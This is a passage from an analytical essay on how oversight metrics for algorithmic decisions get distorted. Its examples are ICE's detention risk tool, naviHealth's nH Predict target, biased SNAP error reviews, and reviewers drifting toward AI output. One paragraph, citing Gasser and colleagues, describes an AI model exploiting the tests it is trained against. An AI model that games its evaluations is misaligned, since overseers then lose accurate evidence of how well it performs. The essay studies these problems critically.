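The officers' objections were also an unstable target. Officers objected to about 4% of recommendations early in the use of one version of the tool, but to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached, even though that version scored risk the same way throughout. Koulish and Calvo found that in the 44 days around the ICE officers' union's endorsement of Donald Trump, officers objected to 26% of low-risk ratings overall, but to 43.5% on the day after the endorsement and 53.1% on the day after that. If ICE had fitted its tool to that week's objections, the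 tool would have partly reflected a political mood.

In 2017, ICE stopped the tool from recommending release, leaving only detention or referral to a supervisor. ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* quotes the Department of Homeland Security as saying the change was meant to match an executive order from President Trump, so overrides were not the stated reason.

*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) found that removing the tool's ability to recommend release cut releases from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Officers followed its detention recommendations only slightly less often than before. By that measure, the new version would have looked nearly as good as the old one.

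### Pressing the human

Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people. The UnitedHealth company naviHealth manages nursing home stays for many Medicare Advantage plans. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of six million earlier patients and estimates how many days of rehabilitation the patient will need.

In November 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the news outlet STAT reported that naviHealth had told its case managers to keep patients' stays close to these estimates (their articles appear on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page). Internal documents set the permitted variance at less than 3% in 2022 and less than 1% in 2023. Former employees said that workers could be disciplined or fired for missing the target, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One of them, Amber Lynch, said the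 company fired her for missing paperwork deadlines and performance goals, including this one.

The company calculated the variance on the total for a group of patients. If the algorithm allotted ten patients 100 days between them, together they could stay no more than 101. This caps the total stay but doesn't measure the gap, because a manager whose patients all left a week early would still meet the target. The 2023 target also included "short stays", such as those of patients who soon went back to the hospital. Suppose ten patients each have an estimate of 17 days, and one returns to the hospital after two. The other nine can then stay 15 days longer between them, so the target becomes easier to meet when a patient gets worse.

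UnitedHealth told STAT that naviHealth neither used the tool to deny care nor gave employees incentives to do so. The company said that doctors make the denials using Medicare's criteria, that the 1% target was one of several performance measures, and that missing it only led supervisors to look more closely at the reasons.

UnitedHealth Group has since made a similar argument in court. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that naviHealth's roughly 2,000 care coordinators may approve care, but only its 122 or so medical directors, all of them doctors, may deny it. The company says the directors do not rely on nH Predict when they deny care.

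Both accounts could be true. If a coordinator thinks a patient needs another week, she can approve it, or she can refer the case to a doctor who may end the coverage. A target gives her a reason to refer more patients around the predicted date. The doctors' denials could then depend on the algorithm even if no doctor looked at its estimate.

A target like this also makes the evidence about the algorithm unreliable. If staff keep stays within 1% of the predictions, the predictions will look very accurate to anyone who later compares the two. If a later version of the algorithm is trained on those stays, its predictions will also be based on the assumption that patients needed no more days than they were given.

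A lawsuit over nH Predict has been in federal court in Minnesota since November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man whose insurer stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The surviving claims are about whether UnitedHealth broke a written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

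The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to hand over records on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined its care coordinators, which could show how much the target mattered. The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it started using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This before-and-after comparison doesn't isolate the algorithm's effect, because naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures.

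No court has yet decided whether the algorithm replaced doctors' judgment. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask to represent a wider class of patients, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

The 90% error rate that news stories often give for nH Predict is the plaintiffs' figure for the share of appealed denials that were reversed, according to Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*. The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, so the 90% figure has the same weakness as an error rate based on appeals against content moderation.

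### Choosing the cases

States found ways to lower the payment error rate in SNAP, the US food benefit, without paying benefits more accurately, even though federal staff recheck many of the reviews used to calculate the rate.

In September 2015, the US Department of Agriculture's inspector general reported that states had biased the reviews. Some had used consultants or committees to reexamine cases in which a reviewer had found an error, looking for ways to reduce or remove it. They did not give the same attention to cases the reviewer had passed.

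Even an honest second review can bias the error rate if it covers only the payments already marked as errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 payments are wrong. The first reviewer misses 20 of them and marks 20 correct payments as wrong, so she still reports the correct total of 100 errors. A committee then reexamines only those 100 and correctly clears the 20 that were fine, which lowers the reported error rate from the true 10% to 8%.

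Some methods were much less innocent. In 2017, Virginia and Wisconsin each agreed to pay about $7 million to settle federal allegations over their reviews. According to the Justice Department, a consultant taught state reviewers techniques such as finding reasons to drop cases with errors from the sample and discouraging recipients from cooperating if their information might reveal an error.

The Department of Agriculture published no national error rate for fiscal 2015 or 2016 because it could not rely on the states' data. The rate was 3.66% in fiscal 2014 and 6.30% in fiscal 2017. States may have made more mistakes in 2017, but more honest reviews probably explain part of the increase.

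The budget law of July 2025 made high error rates far more expensive for states. Under the older penalty rules, a state that pays out $2 billion a year in benefits and has a 12% error rate could owe about $12 million, and only if its rate had been clearly above the national one for two years running. Under the new law, it would owe 15% of its benefit costs, or $300 million a year. The first bills, for fiscal 2028, depend on error rates from fiscal 2025 or 2026, so states already have an incentive to lower their rates.

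The law also makes large sums depend on a few cases. Suppose the $2 billion state reviews 1,000 households that receive an average of $350 each. Setting aside the federal adjustments, it can lower its error rate from 6.1% to 5.9% by removing $700 of errors from the sample. That puts it below the 6% threshold and saves it $100 million.

At the other end of the scale, the law as passed delays the new charges for states with an error rate of about 13.3% or more, so a state at 13% could gain by making more mistakes.

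An agency can also leave cases out by never assessing them. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* reports that a 2024 federal review found ICE had not done a risk assessment for 33% of the people it detained. An override rate can't include them, because there was no recommendation to override.

### Redefining the reference

The human judgment used as the reference can also move toward the machine's on its own. Naito (2026), in *The Supervision Paradox*, argues that this happens to people who supervise generative AI. An engineer watching a boiler can compare its pressure with a written limit, but someone checking an AI-written decision must rely partly on her own sense of what a good decision looks like. Naito argues that as she reads more AI output, its regular style and structure start to seem normal, and errors in that style stop standing out even when she pays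 attention.

This argument is theoretical, and Naito says it is not a completed long-term study. The experiment by Schroeder and colleagues doesn't test it either, because the crowd workers, who mostly accepted GPT-4's labels, could see those labels when they answered. To test for drift, researchers have to look at what people decide when they can't see the machine's answer.

In *Humans Inherit Artificial Intelligence Biases* (2023), Vicente and Matute had volunteers classify images in a simulated medical task, some with help from an AI that made a systematic error. The volunteers who had used the AI kept making the same error after its help stopped.

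Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect in *How Human–AI Feedback Loops Alter Human Perceptual, Emotional and Social Judgements* (2024). People judged whether groups of faces looked more happy or sad, then saw the answer of an AI that leaned toward "sad". Over repeated rounds, the share of groups they called sad before seeing the AI's answer rose from about 50% to about 56%.

Some evidence also comes from professionals. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterward. The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop. The drop also suggests a loss of skill or attention more than a change in what doctors count as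 a growth.

The experiments are good evidence that people can quickly absorb a machine's errors, but the tasks were short and most participants had no expertise in them. A caseworker with twenty years' experience may be much harder to influence. Professional standards could plausibly drift over years of using AI, but nobody has shown how far.

Naito proposes limiting daily caseloads and banning the approval of decisions in batches. Both measures are worthwhile because they would give reviewers time to read, but they may not prevent drift. If exposure itself changes people's standards, a reviewer who carefully studies 30 AI-written decisions a day could absorb their patterns as thoroughly as one who skims 300.

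### Do metrics hide political choices?

Some critics object to governing by numbers even when nobody manipulates the numbers. Legal Theory Blog's *Dean on Performance-Based AI Governance* (2026) presents an argument by Andrea Dean of Georgetown University against approving AI systems based on technical performance, such as accuracy or fairness scores. Dean argues that this approach turns questions about values into technical ones, shifts power from the public to industry, and relies on metrics that soon go out of date.

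*AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) makes a similar point using an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted what patients would cost rather than how ill they were, and an audit of how well it predicted costs could have passed it. But less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients had to be considerably sicker to get the same score. A measure closer to medical need would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

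The criticism applies well to ICE's tool. How much risk justifies detaining someone is a political question, and the administration answered it partly by changing the weights in the tool's software. If an official had said that the new version "reduced the override rate," they would have been describing a policy change as a technical improvement.

But numbers can also expose political choices. Koulish and Calvo could document the edits because ICE had recorded every objection and had to release the data under freedom of information law. The most damaging evidence against naviHealth is a written target. A principle is hard to enforce without such evidence. UnitedHealth had already written in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians make the decisions, but the plaintiffs need the company's internal records to show whether it followed that principle.

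Dean suggests basing regulation on lasting principles and rights, and designing important systems so that they do not rely on AI. For a benefits agency, this could mean keeping enough trained caseworkers to decide claims if it had to switch the software off. That would be expensive, but it would also let the agency keep comparing the software's decisions with human ones.

Gasser and colleagues are more concerned with gaming than with politics. They argue that AI makes the measurement trap worse because test results feed directly into what a model learns to do, with no person in between who might fail or refuse to exploit the test. The danger is real if developers train a model on its agreement with reviewers, but overstated for software that stays fixed after testing, such as a set of rules for benefits claims. Former naviHealth employees describe people adapting to a measure too, because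 they were afraid of losing their jobs.

### Would the usual remedies have worked?

Blind samples would have been most useful at naviHealth. The company could have asked therapists who had not seen the algorithm's estimates to judge how long a random set of patients needed to stay. Their answers would have been a fair test of nH Predict, as long as nobody's job depended on matching it. Blind samples would have done little about the changes at ICE, because officers who judged blind would still have agreed more often with a tool that had been rewritten to suit them.

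Drift is harder to deal with, since a blind judgment may already reflect years of working with the software. An agency could keep a few caseworkers who never use it. It could also have current staff make new blind decisions on some claims that the office settled before the software arrived. If they now reject claims that their predecessors approved under the same rules, the human standard used for comparison has changed. New managers or staff, rather than the software, might have caused the change, but the agency would know that it can't compare this year's disagreement rate with an old one.

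SNAP shows that independent reviewers are not enough if they start late. The federal staff who rechecked the states' reviews worked largely from files the states had put together. Outsiders would do better to draw the sample themselves, contact the households and account for every case that drops out. They could then apply an auditor's upper limit to the error rate and plant a few known errors to test the reviewers.

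Reporting outcomes alongside the gap would help with all four methods. If naviHealth had to publish how many patients returned to the hospital after their coverage ended, the public could see any harm from cutting stays to fit the algorithm. But organizations can manipulate outcome figures as well. The DHS Office of Inspector General found an example in ICE's program for supervising people outside detention. The share of participants recorded as absconding fell from 10.8% in 2010 to 4.9% in 2012. But in 2011 ICE had begun removing many compliant people from the program before their immigration cases ended, and it didn't count those who disappeared afterward. An outcome measure therefore has to follow everyone for the same length of time, whether or not they are still in the program.

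The last remedy is to attach no reward to the number. This removes the motive for most manipulation, but it doesn't prevent the drift, which happens without one. Taken literally, the remedy would also leave the number with no consequences, like Michigan's 93% figure, so an agency could safely ignore it.

A better rule would make a bad number trigger an investigation instead of a payment. For example, a state that must write a corrective action plan for SNAP could also have to accept an outside review. It would still have some reason to hide its errors, but much less than it has with $100 million at stake. Congress could also replace the steps in the new charges with a gradual increase, so that $700 of errors in a sample could never make such a large difference to what a state owes. The heaviest penalties should be for corrupting the measurement, because otherwise a state that reports its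 mistakes can pay more than one that conceals them.
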